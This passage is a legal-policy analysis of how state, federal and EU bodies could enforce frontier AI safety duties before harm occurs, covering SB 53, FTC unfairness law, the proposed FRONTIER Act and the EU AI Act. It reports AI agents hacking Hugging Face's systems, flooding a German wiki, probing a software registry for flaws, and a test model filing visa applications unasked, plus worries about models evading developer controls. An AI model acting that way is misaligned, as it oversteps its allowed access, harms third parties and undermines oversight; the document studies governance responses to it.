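Only a new law can now change which developers SB 53 covers. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Legislature every year, starting by January 2027. Updates may be needed because developers are learning to train capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have let officials lower that threshold, but its fixed $100 million minimum for training cost would still have excluded cheaper models. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change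 which developers it covered, but he would have needed the Legislature's permission to include those that were less well funded or well behind the frontier.

Audits could return to California through a separate bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes a bill that would enroll AI auditors with the Government Operations Agency and set minimum standards for their work. That resembles the accreditation role the Division lost in July 2024, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor.

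### The offices that receive the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, which it must review, and their summaries of risk from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the Midas Project could report a model that deceived its developer, but the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

The office may pass incident reports to other parts of the state government, presumably including the attorney general, but it doesn't have to. Incident reports and reports on internal use are both exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff who need to know may see the reports on internal use. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report with aggregated, anonymized information about incidents.

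It makes sense to report an unfolding disaster to an emergency agency, and the Division's duties included advice on emergencies, but such an agency is a less obvious recipient for a quarterly summary of whether a model might evade its developer's controls. SB 53 does not give the agency power to order a developer to add a safeguard or to fine it for leaving one out.

New York's office in the Department of Financial Services will have somewhat more authority, because the department can fine developers over their disclosure statements. Developers will also pay a share of the state's costs, much as they would have paid the Division's fees.

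In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly, so no other office can hold them back. SB 315 also requires yearly audits, the most important protection that California dropped.

| Body | What it receives | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Whether to share incident reports; which federal reporting rules can replace the state's |
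| California Department of Technology | Evidence and comments on the law's definitions | What to recommend to the Legislature |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports; disclosure statements | Whether to pass incident reports on; fines over disclosure statements |
| Illinois attorney general | Incident reports | Whether to investigate or sue |
| Illinois agency for disclosure statements | Disclosure statements | Fines over those statements |

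None of the administrative offices can penalize a developer for breaking its safety framework.

### What California lost

The Division would not have brought lawsuits, so dropping it left the state's power to enforce the law intact. But the state lost an office that would have had to read the documents and tell the attorney general when something looked wrong. The attorney general's office can investigate on its own initiative and hire experts, and it has sought money for SB 53, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. However, SB 53 does not require the attorney general to review every developer's compliance.

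If the July 2024 version of SB 1047 had been in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a senior officer would have had to certify within 30 days, under penalty of perjury, that the company had complied, and describe how the officer had checked. The bill also required a safety protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. A rule whose meaning depended on the phrase "in conjunction with" might well have failed that test, regardless of the model's capabilities.

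The Division would probably also have learned about the Hugging Face attack quickly. Under SB 1047, an incident was reportable, even if nobody was hurt, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm because a model acted without a user's request or because important controls failed. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of something as serious as mass casualties, but arguing that it wasn't reportable would have been much harder than under SB 53's narrower categories.

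However, the certification, the clearer protocol and the broader reporting duty didn't depend on the Division. The August amendments kept versions of all three and sent the information to the attorney general. California lost them only when the governor vetoed the bill and SB 53 was narrowed. The Division might have been slow, since it had to review certifications only once a year. It could have read OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but the bill gave it no right to test the model.

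Dropping the Division seems to have been a smaller mistake than dropping penalties for violations that haven't yet caused harm, a mistake SB 53 has partly corrected. A specialist office would still have been useful for catching unnoticed violations, because it would have checked each certification without waiting for a complaint or an accident. In California, much of that checking now falls to groups like the Midas Project, which can see only what developers publish.

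## Which federal bodies could enforce safety duties, and under what law?

No federal statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework or follow one, so a federal official acting on the Midas Project's complaint would have to use a law written for another purpose. The best candidate is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government's main consumer protection agency, enforces it against companies in most industries. The FTC doesn't need an injured plaintiff, because the United States has its own interest in seeing federal law obeyed.

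A deception case is the simpler kind. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to her decision, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026). The FTC has long used this test against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar promise. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. But it would face the same difficulty as a state attorney general, because it is hard to bring a deception case against a developer that promises little.

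### Conduct that is "likely to cause" injury

An unfairness case does not require a false statement. The federal test, which New York has adopted in its own law, weighs a practice's benefits against the substantial, unavoidable injury that it "causes or is likely to cause" to consumers. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. The most useful cases on what "likely to cause" covers concern poor computer security, which, like a missing AI safeguard, may harm nobody until someone exploits it.

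Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC called Wyndham's weak security unfair, and in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) the Third Circuit let the case proceed. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required, but the court held that the statute gave fair notice that a company must weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of preventing it.

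The court also wrote that conduct can be unfair "before actual injury occurs", though it didn't need to rely on this because criminals had already used the stolen cards. It rejected the argument that only the hackers were to blame, since a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm that someone else inflicts. The FTC would therefore have an easier time than the woman in Ohio if it feared that criminals would misuse a model.

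*LabMD v. FTC* tested whether the FTC could act when nobody could show that a security failure had led to harm. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. A security company found and copied the file, but the FTC had no evidence of identity theft or any other misuse. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because harm was possible but not probable. The commissioners reversed him in 2016, holding that exposing medical information was itself an injury, and that a practice can also be unfair if the potential injury is large, even when its likelihood is low.

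The commissioners' reading would suit AI catastrophes well. If a missing safeguard creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million, even though the attack is unlikely. But when the Eleventh Circuit put the FTC's order on hold in November 2016, it wrote that it did not read "likely" to include something with "a low likelihood".

The same court threw out the order in 2018 for a different reason. It assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but held that the FTC could not enforce an order to maintain a "reasonable" security program unless the order specified what the program must contain. An order to keep models reasonably safe would have the same defect. The FTC could avoid it by ordering a developer to follow particular steps in the developer's own framework, such as adding the misalignment safeguards before releasing any model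 rated High in cybersecurity.

*FTC v. D-Link* (2017) is even less encouraging. The FTC alleged that D-Link sold internet routers and cameras with well-known security flaws, but a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified a single customer whose data had been taken. The judge let several claims that D-Link had falsely advertised its security proceed, and in 2019 D-Link settled, agreeing to a security program.

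On this evidence, the FTC would have struggled to prove in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was likely to injure consumers. Its case would be stronger after the Hugging Face attack, because repeated losses of control are evidence that more will follow. At either date, a claim based on a false promise about safeguards would be better.

### Money and penalties

The FTC can rarely make a company pay for a first offense. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $1.27 billion order against a payday lender, because the provision the FTC had used for decades to recover money in court authorizes only injunctions. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, winning a case before its own judges and then proving to a court that the conduct was plainly dishonest or fraudulent. These limits matter little before an injury, when there may be no losses to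 refund.

The bigger gap is that a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but the FTC generally needs an earlier order against the company or a specific rule that the company knowingly broke. It can also penalize a company that knowingly does what the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against someone else. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025.

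Facebook went through both steps. It paid nothing when it accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. An order against a frontier developer could eventually lead to a similar penalty, but seven years is a very long time in AI. The FTC could get penalties sooner by writing a rule on safety frameworks, although its procedures for making such rules are unusually slow.

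The FTC can also lose a case by suing too late. It can go straight to federal court for an injunction if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The Third Circuit held in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) that past misconduct alone is not enough, much as *Gwaltney* held for citizen suits. A developer that withdrew its model before the FTC sued would have a good defense, unless the FTC could show that the developer was about to do the same thing again.

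Congress could let the FTC, or a new AI agency, fine developers without going to court, but *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) makes that legally riskier. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager for fraud. The Supreme Court held, 6-3, that he was entitled to a jury, because a fraud penalty resembles claims that courts have traditionally heard. The Court said the case differed from *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which it had let an agency fine employers for breaking workplace safety rules.

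An agency could reasonably argue that skipping a required safety test is more like breaking a workplace rule than committing fraud. A penalty for lying about the test would be much harder to defend. Lower courts have disagreed about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out the Federal Communications Commission's $57 million fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. The Second Circuit upheld a similar fine against Verizon, partly because Verizon could have refused to pay and waited for the government to sue it before a jury. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. Congress can avoid the problem by requiring the government to sue for penalties in federal court, as it already does for FTC penalties.

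### The FTC's inquiry into frontier developers

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said it concerned unfair and deceptive practices and would probably look at harm from rogue AI systems. The same person said the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The inquiry could be an example of enforcement that began before an accident became public, but the report doesn't explain what prompted it.

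The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop* and the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and information about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. It also plans to question senior executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is at least considering a deception case, in which it would compare what the companies told customers with what their records show.

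*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on October 1 that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. No complaint or settlement appears to have followed by early December. The FTC also sent OpenAI a 20-page letter in 2023 about its security practices, use of personal data and model development, but no public case seems to have resulted.

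Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harms their products cause. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This argument works well for a criminal who uses a model to write malware, but less well when OpenAI's agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack. Even then, the FTC could ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain them.

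### A testing center without penalties

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is the closest federal equivalent to California's abandoned Frontier Model Division. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that the Center worked voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A draft bill published that month would establish the Center in law and give it $300 million over three years, but Congress has not passed the bill.

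The Center therefore still depends on developers' consent. It can't require developers to submit models, fine those that refuse, or stop a release. If it had tested GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, OpenAI could have disagreed and released the model anyway. The finding could still have served as evidence if the model later caused harm, because a developer that ignored a government warning would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

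### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has asked developers for more than any statute requires. On September 29, President Trump and several AI companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to install safety systems aimed at major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. ABC News reported that Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary and that Trump called them "morally" binding. Courts don't enforce moral obligations, but the FTC might be able to treat a public pledge as a representation to consumers. It would need evidence that the company broke a specific promise and that the promise mattered to customers, so a general commitment to install "safety systems" might not be enough.

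On October 4, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Its recommendations are due in February 2027.

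This probably does not create a legal duty. The Force called incident reporting a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty for companies that fail to report and no means of monitoring compliance. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, which it would not need to do if it could already punish companies for not reporting.

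Companies may do as officials ask whether or not a statute supports the request, because those that want government contracts and good relations with the President have strong reasons to comply. One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Clayton said that the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat, and Anthropic told the Force that the activity had stopped.

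A request to delay a release would work in much the same way, because no federal statute expressly lets an official block a model on the ground that it may be dangerous. OpenAI postponed its newest model around the end of September over safety concerns, but press reports described this as the company's own choice. To compel a delay, an official would have to rely on a broad reading of another law. In 2023, an order by President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial supply, to make developers report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Using the act to stop a release would be much more aggressive. Export controls might restrict who abroad may receive a model's weights, but they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous within the United States.

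### Enforcement under the FRONTIER Act

The main proposal to fill these gaps is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would give large frontier developers much the same duties as Illinois's SB 315, including a yearly audit and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The bill does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

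The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 may not have required that report.

If a developer breached these duties, the U.S. Attorney General would sue for a civil penalty and could also ask for an injunction. The Under Secretary could not impose fines. Requiring a lawsuit avoids the problem in *Jarkesy*, because the developer could have a jury decide whether it broke the law. A state attorney general who opts in to receive the federal reports could bring the same kind of suit.

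| Violation | Who could sue | Harm required? | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the framework, audit or reporting duties | U.S. Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general | No | $1 million per violation per day |
| Failing to hire or cooperate with an independent verifier | The same | No | $1 million per violation per day |
| Missing or false registration statement | The same | No | $10,000 per day |
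| Disobeying an emergency order | U.S. Attorney General | No | $10 million per violation per day |

The daily count settles how penalties grow when a violation continues, which SB 53 leaves open. In the earlier example, the developer ran a promised test 30 days late. Under SB 53, California could be sure of a maximum penalty of only $1 million. Under H.R. 9925, the maximum would be $30 million (30 × $1 million) if the court treated the missing test as a continuing violation.

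States could also enforce the duties, but their role would be secondary. A state attorney general would normally have to notify the federal government before suing. She could not sue over a violation that the Justice Department was already pursuing, and a later federal case would put hers on hold. The Clean Water Act bars such suits only if the government is prosecuting diligently, but this bar has no such condition. An administration friendly to the defendant could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply, much as South Carolina did with Laidlaw. A state suing in federal court would also have to show standing, probably by relying on *Snapp*.

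Private persons could not sue developers under the bill. The Midas Project could send a confidential incident report to the Under Secretary, who would be free to ignore it.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond SB 53, where the only test is whether a company has kept its own promises. But the bill doesn't clearly oblige a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate, so a company might comply with the law while rejecting the advice.

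A verifier could be too lenient because the developer pays its fees. The Under Secretary must check each verifier's independence under the bill and may demand extra assessments. However, the bill shields licensed verifiers from almost all liability if a catastrophe happens. Victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

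The bill's coverage could also shrink over time, because the Under Secretary can raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Dangerous models that need less computing power could therefore fall outside the law, as they could under SB 53.

### Orders to stop a model

H.R. 9925 would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before completing a full finding, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

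The definition of the danger is broad. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the scale that SB 53 addresses. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk even if the catastrophe could be years away. Under *Clapper*, by contrast, a private plaintiff's injury must be "certainly impending". A judge might still read "imminent" more strictly because such an order is so drastic.

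A developer would have limited protection against a mistaken order. It could ask the Secretary for a quick hearing, but except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A mistaken 45-day suspension could cost a large developer a lot of revenue. But the July attack lasted only about two and a half days, so an official who had to win a lawsuit first would act far too late.

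The emergency section would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials now apply pressure informally, without a written finding, a deadline or a hearing. If the White House pressed a company to hold back a model over such a risk without following the formal procedure, the company could ask a court to declare the demand unlawful, though it might not dare to sue.

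### Federal attacks on state AI laws

While Congress considers these powers, the administration has been trying to weaken state law. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. Trump also used the order to ask the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to explain when the FTC Act displaces state laws (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

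An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal law. The department joined the litigation over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced that law in May before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Colorado law concerned discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of a Justice Department suit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315.

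The FTC responded to the order on July 1 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which commissioners approved 2-0. The statement argues that federal law preempts a state law if it makes an AI company distort its model's accurate answers, because the company would be deceiving its users. The comment period closed on July 31, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed in late November.

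The preemption theory is weak even against the state laws it targets. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, explains that the FTC Act neither expressly displaces state law nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection. The Act could therefore preempt only state laws that a company can't obey without breaking the Act, and courts presume that Congress didn't mean to override the states. Moriarty thinks the statement contains little argument for preemption and is instead a claim of broad FTC power over what AI companies tell the public.

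The statement poses little threat to frontier safety laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents without making its model produce false output. According to Mondaq, the statement also leaves companies free to impose limits that prevent cyberattacks.

Political pressure has had more effect than litigation. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and the state's Republican legislators may have had other reasons for dropping the bill.

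### Section 9(b) and the proposed floor

An act of Congress threatens state enforcement much more than an executive order does. Section 9(b) of H.R. 9925 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Those three areas are the core of SB 53 and its counterparts. Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

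The word "new" could mean only obligations that states create after the bill passes, or any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. California could also argue that the bill's transparency category covers disclosing a framework but not following it, so the state's requirement to follow the framework would survive. But California might well lose, because the ban on enforcing laws "with respect to" these areas is broad.

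Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably survive, because Section 9 preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, including the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. But he could no longer use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53 indirectly if Congress displaced SB 53's duties.

On November 19, Trahan proposed making the section a federal minimum. It would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had released a summary but not the full text by late November.

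Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than the bill's 72 hours. Illinois and the bill both require a yearly audit, so a court would have to compare the details. Penalties are even harder to compare. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation is higher than the bill's $1 million, but the bill's penalty accumulates daily. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by letting states enforce any duty that a company can obey alongside the federal one.

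### Prospects in the new Congress

Unless H.R. 9925 passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her changes would broaden incident reporting and add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

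Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). A bill that protects stronger state laws and creates an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department differs greatly from what the White House requested, although the Force's interest in mandatory incident reporting suggests some room for agreement.

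Speakers at a Washington panel on December 1 doubted that the federal government would soon enact a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's failed bill, was not confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a President to sign one within a year. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

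## How does the European Union enforce without an injured party?

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company that breaks these duties. It doesn't have to sue first or show that the breach hurt anyone.

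The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks.

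SB 53 mainly requires a developer to keep the promises in its own framework, whereas Article 55 requires a provider to deal with the risk regardless of what it has promised. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had done enough about the danger that the model would deceive people or evade control, without having to settle what "in conjunction with" meant. But it is harder to prove that a company did too little than that it broke a specific promise.

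A voluntary Code of Practice makes the duties more precise. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

### A single enforcer

Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" these duties and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 88*). National authorities enforce the act against most other AI systems, but no German regulator could fine OpenAI for breaching Article 55, even after the company's agents took over a German website this year.

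The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has five main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
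|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider is complying |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require the provider to reduce a risk (Article 93) | If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | If this is necessary and appropriate |
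| Fine the provider (Article 101) | If the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, or failed to comply with one of the earlier steps |

None of these requires an injury. The act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety or society, so the Commission can act on a danger before it causes an accident. By contrast, the woman in Ohio would have to show that her own injury was imminent.

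The Commission's power to evaluate models is probably its biggest advantage over American enforcers. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. An attorney general's subpoena produces only records and answers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs a developer's consent to test a model. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Access may still be difficult. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* reported that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders.

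Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" corrective measures, but a provider that refuses can be fined. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that market restrictions have a weakness because a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and is using another.

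The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with less than €500 million in turnover.

By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The Commission would have to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine for skipping a test on a harmless model would probably be far less than €600 million. The provider could appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

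The Commission can fine a provider up to the same maximum for giving it incomplete information. If OpenAI answered a formal request the way Bonta says it answered his subpoena, the Commission could treat the answer itself as a violation.

### Who can complain, and who can make the Commission listen

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then evaluate the model, but the panel can't require an evaluation.

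Companies that build on someone else's model have a right to complain under Article 89. They must describe the facts, identify the rule they think the provider broke and explain why. For example, a software company that sells clinics a patient-records tool built on GPT-6 Astra could complain about a missing safeguard in the model.

Ordinary people have a weaker position. The AI Office has a complaint tool for individuals and organizations, but the Commission describes it as a way to report providers of AI systems that the office supervises. A system is a product, such as ChatGPT, that has a model inside it. The Midas Project could use the tool to complain about ChatGPT, but it has no formal right under Article 89 to complain about the model. An engineer who knows about a missing safeguard can use a separate whistleblower tool.

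The AI Act gives none of these people an express right to compel the Commission to act, and general EU law suggests they can't. The EU treaties allow lawsuits against an institution for failing to act, but only if it had a duty to act. The AI Act says the Commission "may" evaluate or fine a provider. In *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a trader's attempt to make the Commission take France to court, because the Commission was free to decide whether to bring such cases.

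A complainant might at least learn why the Commission rejected its complaint. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), a competition case, an EU court held that the Commission must examine a complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, but may decide which cases to investigate. A company that complained under Article 89 could ask for the same treatment, though no court appears to have decided whether the Commission must provide it.

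Someone challenging a refusal would also have to satisfy the EU's standing rule. Unless the Commission addressed its decision to her, she would usually have to show that it was of "direct and individual concern" to her. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), this has meant that the decision must affect her because of something that distinguishes her from everyone else. A challenge based on a danger that threatens all Europeans equally would fail that test, much as a generalized grievance fails in the United States. National governments and the European Parliament don't have to meet this requirement, but they would still have to show that the Commission had a duty to act.

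Consumer organizations might be able to enforce the AI Act without the Commission. An EU directive on collective lawsuits lets approved groups ask a national court to stop violations that may harm consumers, and the AI Act is among the laws it covers. The groups don't have to prove that any consumer lost anything, which makes this more generous than an American citizen suit, its nearest equivalent. But a developer would argue that Article 88 lets only the Commission enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and that argument might well succeed.

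### What the AI Office has done since August

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The first formal requests for information went out on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.) One set asked about security, independent testing and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Most of the companies known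 to have received a request were therefore asked about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests about safety. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. These may be the August requests, since Virkkunen listed the same subjects.

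An information request is only the first step. No evaluation, corrective measure, market restriction or fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details, so the office may have achieved more than is publicly known.

### Must a company report an incident that hurt nobody?

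Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires harm that has already happened: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider may therefore not have to report a risk before it causes such harm, even though the Commission can act on that risk.

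*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does little to resolve this mismatch because it covers high-risk systems under a different article, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, even if they only reasonably suspect that the model was involved, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

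Three of OpenAI's incidents show where the uncertainty lies:

| Incident in 2026 | What happened | Did OpenAI report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Agents broke into another company's systems | Yes |
| German wiki, spring | Agents left about 18,000 posts on a dormant website | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Agents used a software registry; researchers say they looked for security flaws to exploit | No, as of mid-September |

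The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case because it was a cybersecurity breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack but that the act may not cover future incidents.

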